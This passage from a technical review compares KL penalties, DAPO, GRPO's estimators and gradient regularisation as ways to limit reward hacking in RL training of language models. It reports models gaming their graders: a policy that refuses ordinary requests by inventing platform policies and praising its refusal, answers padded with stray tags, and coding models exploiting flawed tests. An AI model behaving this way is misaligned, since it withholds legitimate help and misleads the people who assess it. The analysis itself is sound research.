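The gold standard, gpt-oss-120b, is imperfect, which limits what this kind of experiment can detect. In other runs, also without a penalty, Liu and colleagues trained policies against judges that reasoned before scoring. This time the scores from gpt-oss-120b kept rising, slowly at first and then much faster after 700 to 1,000 steps. But the outputs showed that the Llama model was refusing ordinary requests. In all of the roughly 100 examples the researchers inspected, it claimed that a platform policy forbade the task, made up the text of that policy, and added a note praising its own refusal. gpt-oss-120b gave such responses high scores.

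The same policy scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares a model's responses with a baseline model's. That placed it above Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek-R1. A fall in the gold score, like the one in the penalty sweep, is therefore good evidence of exploitation, but a rise is much weaker evidence of real improvement, because the policy may have found something that also misleads the gold standard.

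Ackermann and colleagues avoided that problem by using a judge on questions with known answers. They trained Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model as the judge. Given the problem, the correct answer, and the policy's reasoning and answer, the judge scored correctness from 1 to 5. They rescaled this score to between 0 and 2 and added rewards for following the required format. They measured test accuracy with a rule-based check, so a wrong answer that misled the judge did not count as correct.

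Without a penalty, the judge's scores climbed sharply while the smaller policy's test accuracy peaked early. The policy learned to fill its responses with unnecessary brackets and invented HTML tags, and the judge scored these responses highly even though it was given the correct answer. The policy with 1.5 billion parameters, the same size as the judge, fell from 37.5% accuracy before RL to 1.9% after RL without a penalty, but reached 55.5% with a penalty at β = 0.05.

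This is the largest benefit of a penalty in any of these experiments, but it comes from one run with the penalty and one without. The researchers ran three random seeds for the 0.5-billion-parameter policy. Its accuracy rose from 3.0% before RL to 20.7% without the penalty (standard deviation 3.8 points) and 24.2% with it (standard deviation 1.7 points). The 3.5-point difference is about one and a half times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

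### Verifiers

On GSM8K, Ackermann and colleagues also replaced the judge with a rule that checked the final answer, and kept everything else the same. The larger policy reached 72.9% accuracy without the penalty and 72.4% with it. The smaller one reached 52.1% without the penalty and 44.2% with it, a gap far bigger than the variation between seeds.

The formula for the optimal policy doesn't explain that loss. A correct answer earned 2 points more than a wrong one, so at β = 0.05 the optimal policy multiplies the initial model's odds of a correct answer by $e^{40}$. It should therefore almost always be right on any training problem that the initial model solves even occasionally. The loss must come from the path that training took. The penalty slows every change, including the useful ones, and the smaller model had much more to change because it began at 3.0%. Ackermann and colleagues also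 reused β from their instruction-following experiments without tuning it, so a smaller value might have reduced the loss.

With the penalty on, replacing the judge with the rule raised the larger model's accuracy from 55.5% to 72.4% and the smaller one's from 24.2% to 44.2%. The penalty prevented the larger model's collapse under the judge, but it left both models well below the accuracy they reached with a reliable grader.

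Liu and colleagues also tested the penalty with a reliable reward rule, when training the reasoning judges. A program can compute this reward, which depends on how close a judge's score is to the score from gpt-oss-120b. The KL penalty did not improve the judges, and the researchers left it out. The best judges came after only 100 to 200 steps of RL, and they were chosen by performance on separate validation data, which is a form of early stopping.

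Training without a penalty can have problems even when the reward rule has no known flaw. On MATH, a set of harder competition problems, Ackermann and colleagues trained the larger model without regularisation and grouped the test questions by how well the initial model did on similar ones. In the hardest group, accuracy rose from 11.7% to 15.2% in the first 250 steps, then slipped to 14.3% by step 1,000. In the easiest group, it rose from 83.0% to 87.0% and then to 87.9%. They describe this as hacking the reward by concentrating on easy questions, though it is not an exploit. They did not run a KL-penalised model on MATH, so this result doesn't show whether the penalty would have helped. Their own method, which penalises large gradients, gave more even gains.

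GSM8K has few obvious ways to earn a reward from an answer-matching rule without solving the problem. By contrast, in work published in June 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) trained models on coding problems in environments with three known flaws, each of which let a program pass the tests without solving the problem. They told the model about the flaws in its instructions and asked it not to use them, but rewarded it for passing the tests by any method, with a small extra reward for the right format. The researchers kept only problems that the model solved less than 2% of the time, so honest attempts almost never earned the main reward.

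One experiment compared DAPO's training objective with a version that added a KL penalty at β = 0.02, which made up about 2–3% of the loss. A 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, trained with three random seeds, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, trained once, both learned to exploit flaws in the reward whether or not the penalty was applied. The penalised models' written reasoning generally reflected the exploit less often than the unpenalised models' did.

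The set-up was close to a worst case for the penalty. The same three exploits worked on every problem, the model had read about them in its instructions, and honest work almost never earned reward. The experiments by Li and colleagues in the previous section showed that shared weights tend to spread an exploit that works on every prompt. The researchers at UK AISI describe their work as preliminary and acknowledge that the exploits were very easy. Still, their results show that a small penalty, even combined with a direct instruction, can fail to stop models from learning an exploit.

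### Why the results disagree

The table puts the comparisons side by side. The percentages are win rates for AlpacaFarm and test accuracies for GSM8K.

| Study | Grader | Policy (parameters) | β | Before RL | No penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* | Reward model (1.2B) | GPT-3 (1.2B) | Several | – | Gold score rises, then falls | Same gold score at the same KL |
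| Ackermann and colleagues, AlpacaFarm | Reward model | Qwen 2.5 (0.5B) | Tuned | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% |
| | | Qwen 2.5 (1.5B) | Tuned | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% |
| | | Qwen 2.5 (3B) | Tuned | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% |
| Liu and colleagues | Judge (14B) | Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.001–0.1 | – | Exploits the judge | Similar exploitation at every weight |
| Ackermann and colleagues, GSM8K | Judge (1.5B) that sees the answer | Qwen 2.5 (0.5B) | 0.05 | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% |
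| | | Qwen 2.5 (1.5B) | 0.05 | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| | Rule | Qwen 2.5 (0.5B) | 0.05 | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| | | Qwen 2.5 (1.5B) | 0.05 | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| UK AISI | Tests with known flaws | Olmo 3 and Qwen 2.5 (32B) | 0.02 | – | Learns to exploit | Learns to exploit |

Much of the disagreement fits the earlier prediction that the outcome depends on how common honest answers are at the start and whether an exploit outscores them. On GSM8K, a correct answer can earn the judge's top score, so if the judge marks it properly, an exploit can at best tie with it. When two responses tie, the penalised optimum keeps their initial odds. The larger model answered 37.5% of the problems correctly before RL, and responses full of stray brackets were presumably much rarer, so those odds strongly favoured correct answers. Training without the penalty need not preserve the odds, and the larger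 model's unpenalised run ended with almost no correct answers. The smaller model started with only 3.0% correct, so the penalty had less favourable odds to preserve.

In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the task was open-ended, and a decent honest response will often score below 9, so an exploit can outscore it. The penalty weights were too small to cancel even a modest gap in scores. In the coding environments, honest solutions and exploits both passed the tests and earned the same reward, but honest solutions made up less than 2% of attempts. If exploits were at least as common as honest solutions at the start, which is plausible when the instructions describe them, a penalty that preserved the initial odds would have kept them at least as common.

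This explanation was inferred after the results were known. None of the four studies reports how often the initial policy produced the exploit or how far the exploit outscored honest answers, and both numbers are needed to predict which β would have worked. The GSM8K run that reached 55.5% accuracy could also have learned too slowly to find the exploit, in which case more training might have produced the same collapse.

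Different values of β don't explain why the penalty prevented a collapse in the GSM8K judge experiment but not in Liu and colleagues' experiment. On GSM8K, one point on the judge's scale was worth 0.5 in reward, so at β = 0.05 the policy could move 10 nats from the reference to gain it. One point was also worth 10 nats at the largest weight Liu and colleagues tried, if scores within a group had a standard deviation of about 1. The other weights in their sweep were 2 to 100 times smaller, so they were even less likely to help.

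Tuning explains more of the difference between the AlpacaFarm and GSM8K results. On AlpacaFarm the researchers picked the best β for each model, so a harmful value would not appear in the table. On GSM8K they used a single value for both models and both graders, and the table includes a case where it did harm. A developer with a trustworthy measure of the true reward can tune β as on AlpacaFarm, but one without it may end up with an untuned value, as on GSM8K.

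The results don't vary consistently with the strength of the judge either. The penalty helped most with a judge of 1.5 billion parameters and failed with one of 14 billion. In runs without the penalty, however, Liu and colleagues found that larger judges delayed the decline. On GSM8K, a small policy trained without regularisation against a stronger judge matched one trained with gradient regularisation against the weakest judge. Because a penalty and a stronger judge can both postpone exploitation, a comparison that stops after a fixed number of steps may make either appear to prevent it.

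Early stopping, by contrast, could have made the penalty look less useful. On GSM8K with the judge, the smaller policy's accuracy peaked early in the unpenalised runs, but the table gives its accuracy at the end of training. A developer who checked accuracy with the rule could have kept a better checkpoint. This does not apply to AlpacaFarm, where every run stopped early and the penalised models still won more often. Early stopping is of little use in the coding environments, where honest solutions were so rare that there may have been no good checkpoint to keep.

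The effect of model size is hard to separate from chance. In the GSM8K experiments, the penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 7.9 points under the rule and raised the larger model's by 53.6 points under the judge. But the larger model has only one run per condition. Even at the smaller size, where the judge never caused a complete collapse on average, unpenalised accuracy varied between seeds by more than the penalty improved it. Work by Gao and colleagues also suggests that larger policies may not be better at finding exploits or benefit more from a restraint. They found that policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters over-optimised a reward model by almost the same amount, and that their gold scores peaked at nearly the same KL.

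## Why did DAPO and other reasoning recipes drop the penalty?

DAPO omits the KL penalty because a model learning long reasoning was expected to move far from its initial policy, which made the restriction unnecessary. It deals with exploits separately, by rewarding only answers that a program can check. It reports no run that isolates the effect of removing the penalty. Developers who dropped the penalty later mostly cite faster learning or higher reward. Several research groups have also found that GRPO computes the penalty's gradient incorrectly, so part of the penalty's poor record may come from the implementation.

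### What DAPO changed

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance and Tsinghua University developed DAPO (Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization) after getting disappointing results from plain GRPO. On AIME 2024, a US school mathematics competition, GRPO brought the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 base model to 30%, whereas DeepSeek had reported 47% for the same model. DAPO brought it to 50%.

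For each question, DAPO samples a group of $G$ responses and maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\sum_i L_i}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{L_i}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_{i,t},\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,\hat{A}_{i,t}\big)\right],$$

using only groups that contain at least one right and one wrong answer. The symbols are the same as in GRPO's objective, and the β term is gone. The four techniques are:

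- **Clip-higher.** DAPO raises the upper clipping limit to 0.28 and keeps the lower one at 0.2. With a limit of 0.2, an update has no incentive to raise a token from a probability of 0.01 beyond 0.012, while a token already at 0.9 has no effective limit. Yu and colleagues found that GRPO's responses quickly became nearly identical, and the higher limit kept them more varied.
- **Dynamic sampling.** DAPO discards groups in which every response passes or every one fails, since their advantages are all zero, and samples more questions until the batch is full.
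- **Token-level loss.** GRPO averages within each response first, so each token in a long response counts for less. DAPO averages over all tokens in the group.
- **Overlong reward shaping.** Responses lose reward gradually as they grow from 16,384 to 20,480 tokens, the maximum length, up to a deduction of 1.

The team added these changes one after another. Ignoring truncated responses raised the AIME score from 30% to 36%, clip-higher to 38%, the length deduction to 41%, the token-level loss to 42%, and dynamic sampling to 50%. No step adds or removes the KL penalty, so the scores don't measure its effect.

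Clip-higher helps any rare response that earns reward, including an exploit. In the first section's two-outcome example, a limit of 0.28 lets the exploit pass 50% probability after 16 steps instead of 22.

### The reason was room to learn

Yu and colleagues justify omitting the KL penalty from DAPO by contrasting it with RLHF, where the goal is to align a model without moving it far from its initial policy. A model that learns long reasoning can move far from that policy, they write, and "thus this restriction is not necessary". They offer no further argument, and the fact that a model moves far doesn't show that the movement is harmless.

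A KL penalty that hardly affects a short summary can outweigh the reward for a long solution. If a 16,384-token response diverges from the reference policy by an average of only 0.01 nats per token, the total is 164 nats. At the β of 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*, the penalty is 6.6 units of GRPO's rescaled reward, while the difference between passing and failing is only 2 units when half of a group passes.

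To avoid reward exploitation, DAPO replaces the reward model, which is prone to it, with a rule that gives 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for any other. Mathematical answers come in many forms, which makes parsers unreliable, so DAPO used a language model to rewrite the questions to have integer answers. For example, a question whose answer was $11 - 2\sqrt{6}$ now gives the form $k - m\sqrt{n}$ and asks for $k + m + n$, which is 19. The dataset has about 17,000 problems.

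Integer answers make the verifier less likely to reject correct work, but they can also lead it to accept errors. A model that wrongly arrives at $10 - 3\sqrt{6}$ also answers 19 and earns full reward. The correct and incorrect responses get the same reward, so a KL penalty would not have changed the odds between them at the optimum either.

The rule didn't guarantee that training reward reflected real skill. Yu and colleagues report that the final reward on the training problems often had little correlation with accuracy on validation problems, which they interpret as overfitting. Developers expect a KL penalty to limit such overfitting, among other benefits, but the team did not test whether it would have helped here.

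### What later recipes do

The penalty is becoming less common among developers who publish their methods. Lambert notes that reasoning recipes often dropped it to help learning, and that recipes for tool-using models have continued the trend. Z.ai removed it from GLM-5's recipe "to accelerate RL improvement". Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 have no KL penalty and no reference policy, though Lambert does not give the company's reason.

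In developing TMax, a recipe for training models to use the command line, Lambert and his co-authors found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set β to zero. Their main problem was drift between the policy being trained and the one that had generated the samples, which a penalty toward the initial policy isn't designed to reduce. Instabilities grew when a task took more than ten turns and were absent below five.

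Some recipes keep the penalty. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 used GRPO with its KL loss. It also cites ProRL, a recipe for long training runs that keeps a penalty but periodically resets the reference policy so that the model can keep moving away from its initial version. According to Lambert, the open-instruct training library has a fixed β of 0.05, although the OLMo 2 run he shows from it used zero.

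Outsiders don't know whether OpenAI, Anthropic or Google penalise KL when training their leading models, or toward which policy. Lambert's survey gives no example from any of the three, and Yu and colleagues complained that OpenAI's announcement of o1 and DeepSeek's report on R1 left out key details of training.

Saving memory is another practical reason to drop the penalty, because a trainer that uses it normally has to keep the reference model loaded.

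Another reason Lambert gives for dropping the penalty is that verifiable rewards are much less prone to over-optimisation than reward models. This is plausible for checking answers to mathematics problems, but it is a weaker reason for coding tests, since the UK AISI models learned to pass flawed tests without solving the problems.

He adds that training on a model's own samples already limits drift. He cites *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2026), which found that among solutions that do equally well on a new task, RL tends toward those closest to the original policy in KL. This may explain why models trained without a penalty keep most of their other skills. It is less reassuring about exploits, because the closest behaviour that earns reward may be an exploit the initial model already uses.

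### How much learning the penalty costs

Experiments with reliable verifiers support the complaint that the penalty slows learning, at least at the strengths tested. Ackermann and colleagues' smaller model lost accuracy on GSM8K with the penalty. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 mathematics model for about 200 steps, and its training reward stayed below zero with β = 0.5 but rose well above zero without a penalty. *A Comedy of Estimators* reports that accuracy fell as β rose from 0.05 to 1 when a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model were trained on competition mathematics.

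Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, studied where in a response the penalty hinders learning. They trained an 85-million-parameter GPT-2 model to add numbers of up to seven digits, writing out each step, then used RL to teach it eight-digit sums, with a reward of 1 for a correct sum. Most failures came from a few "critical tokens", where the model should have copied one more digit than it was used to but closed the bracket instead. The initial model was much less certain at these tokens than elsewhere.

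With the standard penalty, the probability of the right choice at these tokens often rose and then fell back to its initial level, probably because of the penalty. The researchers then multiplied the penalty at each token by the 150th power of the initial model's certainty there. On a scale from 0 to 1, certainty was about 0.13 lower at critical tokens than at others. If it was close to 1 at the other tokens, the new penalty was roughly a billion times weaker at critical tokens and almost unchanged elsewhere. The model then learned the longer sums substantially better.

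The experiment shows that a strong penalty can block a necessary change, but it doesn't test a weak one. Vassoyan and colleagues compared two forms of penalty at weights of 5 and 10, with no run without a penalty. At β = 5 and a reward of 1, the optimal policy's odds of a correct sum are only $e^{0.2} \approx 1.2$ times the initial model's. Many recipes use weights a hundred times smaller. In a sweep over different powers, the new penalty had only a slight advantage, and the error margins were wide. Loosening the penalty wherever the initial model is unsure would also make it easier to learn an exploit that starts at such a point, for example where the model chooses between continuing to work and guessing.

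### How a trainer estimates the KL

Trainers can estimate the KL from sampled responses in several ways. For a sampled token, let $\delta = \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$ be its probability under the reference policy divided by its probability under the current one. The common estimators are

$$k_1 = -\ln\delta, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\ln\delta)^2, \qquad k_3 = \delta - 1 - \ln\delta.$$

$k_1$ is the log-ratio from the definition of KL. $k_3$ adds $\delta - 1$ to this, which averages to zero over the current policy's samples, so the two have the same average. But $k_3$ is never negative and usually varies less from sample to sample, which is why GRPO uses it.

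In the two-outcome example, training has raised the probability of an exploit from 1% to 50%, and the KL is 1.61 nats. The estimators give the following values.

| Estimator | If the sample is an exploit ($\delta = 0.02$) | If it is honest ($\delta = 1.98$) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | 3.91 | −0.68 | 1.61 |
| $k_2$ | 7.65 | 0.23 | 3.94 |
| $k_3$ | 2.93 | 0.30 | 1.61 |

Training uses only the gradient of the penalty, and an accurate estimate of the KL's size can still produce a bad gradient. Differentiating the KL gives

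$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\big[(-\ln\delta + 1)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\big[-\ln\delta\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\big].$$

The 1 drops out because probabilities always add up to 1, so they cannot all rise together. The correct coefficient for each sample is therefore $-\ln\delta$, the log-ratio.

A trainer can put an estimator in the reward, where it is treated as a constant and becomes the coefficient. With $k_1$ this gives the correct gradient. The trainer can instead put the estimator in the loss and differentiate it, so the coefficient is the estimator's slope. The slope of $k_1$ is always 1, regardless of the reference policy. The slope of $k_2$ is $-\ln\delta$, which is the correct coefficient, even though $k_2$ gives the wrong value for the KL itself. The slope of $k_3$, which GRPO uses, is $1 - \delta$.

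Liu and colleagues show that $1-\delta$ approximates $-\ln\delta$ well only when the two policies are close. If a token has become 50 times as likely as under the reference policy, the correct coefficient is 3.9 and GRPO's is 0.98. At 5,000 times as likely, the correct coefficient is 8.5 and GRPO's is still about 1. So as an exploit becomes more common, GRPO's pull toward the reference policy hardly increases for each sampled exploit.

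The penalty's effect on training also depends on how often each response appears. The next table shows how strongly the penalty pushes down the log-odds of the exploit in the two-outcome example, per unit of β and averaged over samples. The exploit's initial probability is 1% in every case.

| Estimator and position | Exploit now at 6% | At 50% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ in reward (correct) | 0.10 | 1.15 | 0.36 |
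| $k_3$ in loss (GRPO) | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.94 |
| $k_3$ in reward | 0.05 | 0.66 | −0.58 |
| $k_1$ in loss | 0 | 0 | 0 |

While the exploit is spreading, GRPO's version of the KL penalty pulls less than half as hard as the correct penalty. It pulls harder once the exploit dominates, but almost all of that pull comes from the rare honest responses. When 95% of responses are exploits, a group of 16 contains no honest response 44% of the time, and the pull in those groups is only about 0.05.

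When 95% of responses are exploits, putting $k_3$ in the reward reverses its effect, so the penalty pushes the model further from its initial policy. An honest response gets a penalty of 15.8 and an exploit only 3.6, because $k_3$ grows quickly for responses that have become much rarer than they were under the reference policy.

### The missing weight in GRPO

*On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) identifies another problem with GRPO's gradient. Trainers usually sample a batch of responses from the old policy and then take several gradient steps on it (16 in DAPO). After the first step, the samples no longer come from the policy being trained. To correct for this, trainers multiply each sample by an importance weight, the same ratio $\rho$ that clipping uses. GRPO applies this weight to the advantage but not to the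 KL term. PPO avoids the mistake because its KL penalty is part of the reward, which $\rho$ already multiplies.

The correction is to use $\rho\,k_3$ in place of $k_3$. It does more than reweight old samples, because the trainer also differentiates $\rho$:

$$\nabla_\theta(\rho\,k_3) = \rho\,\big[k_3 + (1-\delta)\big]\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta = -\rho\ln\delta\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta.$$

The result is the correct coefficient times the weight. For the exploit at 50%, the two parts, 2.93 and 0.98, add up to 3.91. This also holds on the first gradient step, when $\rho = 1$, so the missing weight matters even if a trainer takes only one step per batch.

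Applied token by token, $k_2$ in the loss penalizes the KL at each token given the text before it, but ignores how an early token affects the divergence of the rest of the response. With $k_1$ in the reward, the update for every token depends on the whole response's log-ratio. Liu and colleagues treat the two methods as equivalent, but their proof takes a whole response as a single action, so it doesn't cover the token-level loss, where the equivalence fails.

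In an undated note on the same problem, Zang argues that a KL penalty in the loss has to use the whole vocabulary at each position, not just the sampled token. Summing over every possible next token removes the need for the estimator and the weight at that position, but the trainer needs the full probability distributions of both models.

### What better implementations achieve

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, training results mostly matched the theory. With $k_3$ in the reward, training partly or completely collapsed at all four values of β. With $k_1$ in the loss, training was often unstable, presumably because the useless gradient still added noise. When it was stable, it behaved like training without a penalty. GRPO's version was stable but did worse than the correct version, $k_1$ in the reward. At β = 0.05, the correct version improved Qwen's accuracy by 6% on average on mathematics and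 19% on college science questions, in relative terms, and Llama's by 16% and 4%.

The same experiments also covered asynchronous training, in which the model that writes the responses lags behind the one being trained. With β = 0.005, both $k_1$ in the reward and GRPO's version of the penalty kept training stable in cases where it was unstable without a penalty. This benefit concerns training stability rather than reward exploitation.

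These comparisons show that the choice of estimator matters, but not that a correct penalty beats having none when training is already stable. With $k_1$ in the reward, accuracy still fell as β rose, so keeping the model close to the initial policy can lower accuracy even when the gradient is correct.

In the best-known positive result for a penalty, Zhang and colleagues compare one directly with DAPO and report gains of up to 6 percentage points on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on DAPO's dataset with responses of up to 8,000 tokens. The table gives accuracy at step 400, with the best accuracy during training in brackets. The last two rows are their versions with a clipped importance weight, which differ in the order of the KL.

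| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.5% (44.0%) | 33.5% (40.6%) |
| DAPO | 54.4% (57.4%) | 44.7% (47.4%) |
| Penalty on $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$ | 59.1% (59.6%) | 48.3% (50.3%) |
| Penalty on $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{old}})$ | 57.1% (57.8%) | 50.7% (52.1%) |

Each year's competition has 30 problems, so 6 points is about two problems, and the results don't include the variation between random seeds. Another of the new methods did worse than DAPO on the 2024 problems, scoring at most 52.6%. The new methods also use DAPO's dynamic sampling, length deduction and clipping limits, so the gap to GRPO reflects many changes at once. No run in the comparison changes only the importance weight.

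More importantly for exploits, the penalty in these runs pulls toward a periodically updated reference rather than the initial policy. Zhang and colleagues reset the reference to the current policy after a set number of steps or when the average KL per token passes a limit. They do this partly to avoid holding the model too close to its initial version. Resetting also saves memory, because the trainer can store the old policy's probabilities for the sampled tokens instead of keeping a second model loaded.

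As the earlier calculation with repeated resets showed, this kind of penalty does not limit the total change, so an exploit that outscores honest work can still take over gradually. The results therefore support using a well-implemented penalty to stabilize training, but they do not address DAPO's objection to a fixed reference. Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy on mathematics problems and did not test whether their penalty reduces exploits.

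## Do other constraints on the policy limit exploits better?

Some constraints have done better than a fixed KL penalty in direct comparisons, but each relies on a guess about what exploits look like. The best evidence is for gradient regularisation, which penalises the size of the policy gradient. It beat a KL penalty on maths problems and general instructions. Moving the reference policy during training helped on one summarisation task but made little difference on another dataset. Replacing KL with a different divergence can penalise rare exploits much more heavily, but at the optimum it still can't distinguish an exploit from a correct answer that earns the same reward. Penalising only doubtful responses can distinguish them, if something other than the reward identifies which responses are doubtful.

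### Moving the reference

The simplest change is to keep the KL penalty but periodically reset its reference to the current policy, as in the iterative variant in *DeepSeekMath* and the ProRL recipe. According to Ackermann and colleagues, ProRL resets the reference when the reward stops rising, so that the KL term doesn't outweigh the reward.

If each round reaches its optimum, k rounds of training with a reset between rounds end at the same policy as a single run with a fixed reference and a KL coefficient of $\beta/k$, because each round multiplies a response's weight by $e^{R/\beta}$, as calculated earlier. If resets work better than a smaller β, the reason must be the path that training takes.

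This is a problem when a rare exploit earns more reward than honest answers. In the earlier example, honest answers with a reward of 0.7 make up 20% of the initial policy's responses, and an exploit with a reward of 1 appears once in 10,000 responses. At β = 0.2, exploits make up 0.2% of responses after one round, 1% after two, 47% after five and 99.9% after ten.

Ackermann and colleagues tested resets on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts to summarise. They used an 8-billion-parameter reward model in place of the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on 278,496 pairs of summaries labelled by this model, then used it to measure how often each policy's summary beat a reference summary.

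| Policy | Before RL | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO, resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

For Pythia 1B, weakening the penalty did not match the resets at any fixed value of β tested. A fixed β = 0.06 has the same optimum as five rounds with resets at β = 0.3. By step 1,200, these two runs had similar scores from the training reward model, but the run with resets scored much higher on the stand-in for the true reward. Lowering β each round while keeping the initial policy as the reference helped, but still did not match the resets.

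They explain this by how sensitive the policy is to small changes in its weights. After each reset, the gradient grew sharply as the reward climbed, then shrank once the reward levelled off. As it shrank, random changes to the weights reduced the reward less, and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's own summaries. The next round then began from a region where the reward was more trustworthy. Longer rounds worked better, which fits this account, but the researchers settled on 200 steps per round because longer ones took too much compute. They also suggest that each reset holds the policy near the good region it has just found, while a weaker pull toward the initial policy does not.

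The benefit did not appear on AlpacaFarm, the set of general instructions. The policies trained with resets won 17.4%, 27.1% and 49.2% of comparisons at the three model sizes. These win rates were within 0.5 points of the KL-penalised policies' at the two smaller sizes and 3.6 points lower at the largest. So the evidence that resets protect against reward errors comes mainly from one summarisation task with a simulated true reward.

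### Penalising the gradient

If resets help because they lead to smaller gradients, a trainer could penalise the gradient directly. Ackermann and colleagues propose to maximise

$$J(\theta) - \gamma\, \lVert \nabla_\theta J(\theta) \rVert^2,$$

where $J$ is the expected proxy reward and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. No reference policy appears in it, so the model can move as far from its initial version as the reward takes it.

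The argument for a gradient penalty rests on the assumption that many exploits sit on narrow spikes of the proxy reward. For example, a judge may give top marks to a wrong answer in a peculiar format and low marks to almost the same answer without it. Penalising the gradient is known to steer training toward flat maxima, where small changes in the weights barely reduce the reward. Such changes shift the policy's responses slightly, so at a flat maximum the policy should rarely produce two similar responses with very different proxy rewards. If the true reward changes gradually, two similar responses can't differ that much in quality, so any such pair is evidence of a grading error.

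When similar responses have similar true rewards, large gaps between their proxy rewards put a lower bound on the reward model's error. Suppose the true rewards of two similar responses differ by at most 0.5 but their proxy rewards differ by more than 3. Under the Bradley–Terry model, which converts a reward gap into the probability that people prefer one response, people prefer either response at most 62% of the time, while the proxy predicts at least 95% for one of them. If one pair in ten is like this, the reward model's average prediction loss is at least 0.02 nats higher than that of the true reward. The absence of such pairs doesn't prove that the reward model is accurate.

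Language models also violate the assumptions. The proof treats a response as a point in continuous space with Gaussian noise around it, but a language model chooses discrete tokens, and there is no obvious way to measure the distance between two responses. The assumption of gradual change is doubtful in mathematics, where changing a final answer from 19 to 18 can make a correct response wrong. The researchers acknowledge both problems and rely on experiments to show that the method carries over to language models.

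Computing the gradient of a squared gradient norm exactly would be expensive, so they estimate it from two ordinary gradients:

1. Sample responses and compute the gradient $g_1$ of the training loss at the current weights.
2. Move the weights a small distance $\varepsilon g_1$, in the direction that makes the loss worse.
3. Compute a second gradient $g_2$ there, on the same responses.
4. Restore the original weights and update them with $g_1 + \frac{\gamma}{\varepsilon}(g_2 - g_1)$.

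In the GSM8K runs, both $\gamma$ and $\varepsilon$ were 0.001, so the update reduces to $g_2$, the gradient that the trainer computes at a slightly worse point and applies to the original weights. On MATH, the second gradient raised the time per update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which hardly matters when generating the responses takes 7.4 seconds.

The table gives win rates for AlpacaFarm and test accuracies for GSM8K, with the difference in percentage points from the KL-penalised and unpenalised runs.

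| Task and grader | Policy | Gradient regularisation | Against KL penalty | Against no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, judge | 0.5B | 41.0% | +16.8 | +20.3 |
| | 1.5B | 67.8% | +12.3 | +65.9 |
| GSM8K, rule | 0.5B | 56.2% | +12.0 | +4.1 |
| | 1.5B | 75.7% | +3.3 | +2.8 |
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 0.5B | 18.5% | +1.6 | +5.7 |
| | 1.5B | 29.2% | +1.6 | +7.5 |
| | 3B | 59.2% | +6.4 | +15.0 |

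The result for the smaller model with the judge is the most convincing. It averages three seeds with a standard deviation of 2.8 points, so the 16.8-point gain over the KL penalty is unlikely to be due to chance. For the middle model, gradient regularisation beat the KL penalty in all three AlpacaFarm repeats, by 1.6 to 3.2 points. But with the most accurate of the three reward models, resets did best, at 42.4% against 40.2%.

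The GSM8K comparison may slightly favour gradient regularisation, because the researchers tried two learning rates for it and for unpenalised training but report the KL runs only at the lower one. They tuned neither β nor $\gamma$ on these problems. On TL;DR, they compared versions of gradient regularisation using single runs. The best version had a win rate of 58.4% with Pythia 1B, below the 62.2% for a tuned KL penalty and the 78.1% for resets. Those runs may have used different settings, but they leave it unclear whether gradient regularisation beats KL on every task.

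The regularisation also doesn't make up for a bad grader. The regularised policies trained with the judge still finished 15 and 8 points below those trained with the rule.

Part of the gain under the rule came from a conflict within the reward. Formatting could earn up to 3 points but a correct answer only 2, and unpenalised training concentrated on the format. The regularised policies followed the format slightly less well but solved more problems. On the harder MATH problems, the unpenalised model got worse at the hardest questions late in training, and gradient regularisation raised overall accuracy from 54.8% to 57.6%.

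### Flat exploits

Ackermann and colleagues warn that the method could favour flat exploits. They did not observe any in their experiments and say they know of no proxy reward that has them. But some exploits from earlier sections look like candidates, because small changes to the response would still earn full reward. A program that rewrites its own checker passes regardless of what else it contains, and a list of train labels passes a labels-only verifier on every puzzle.

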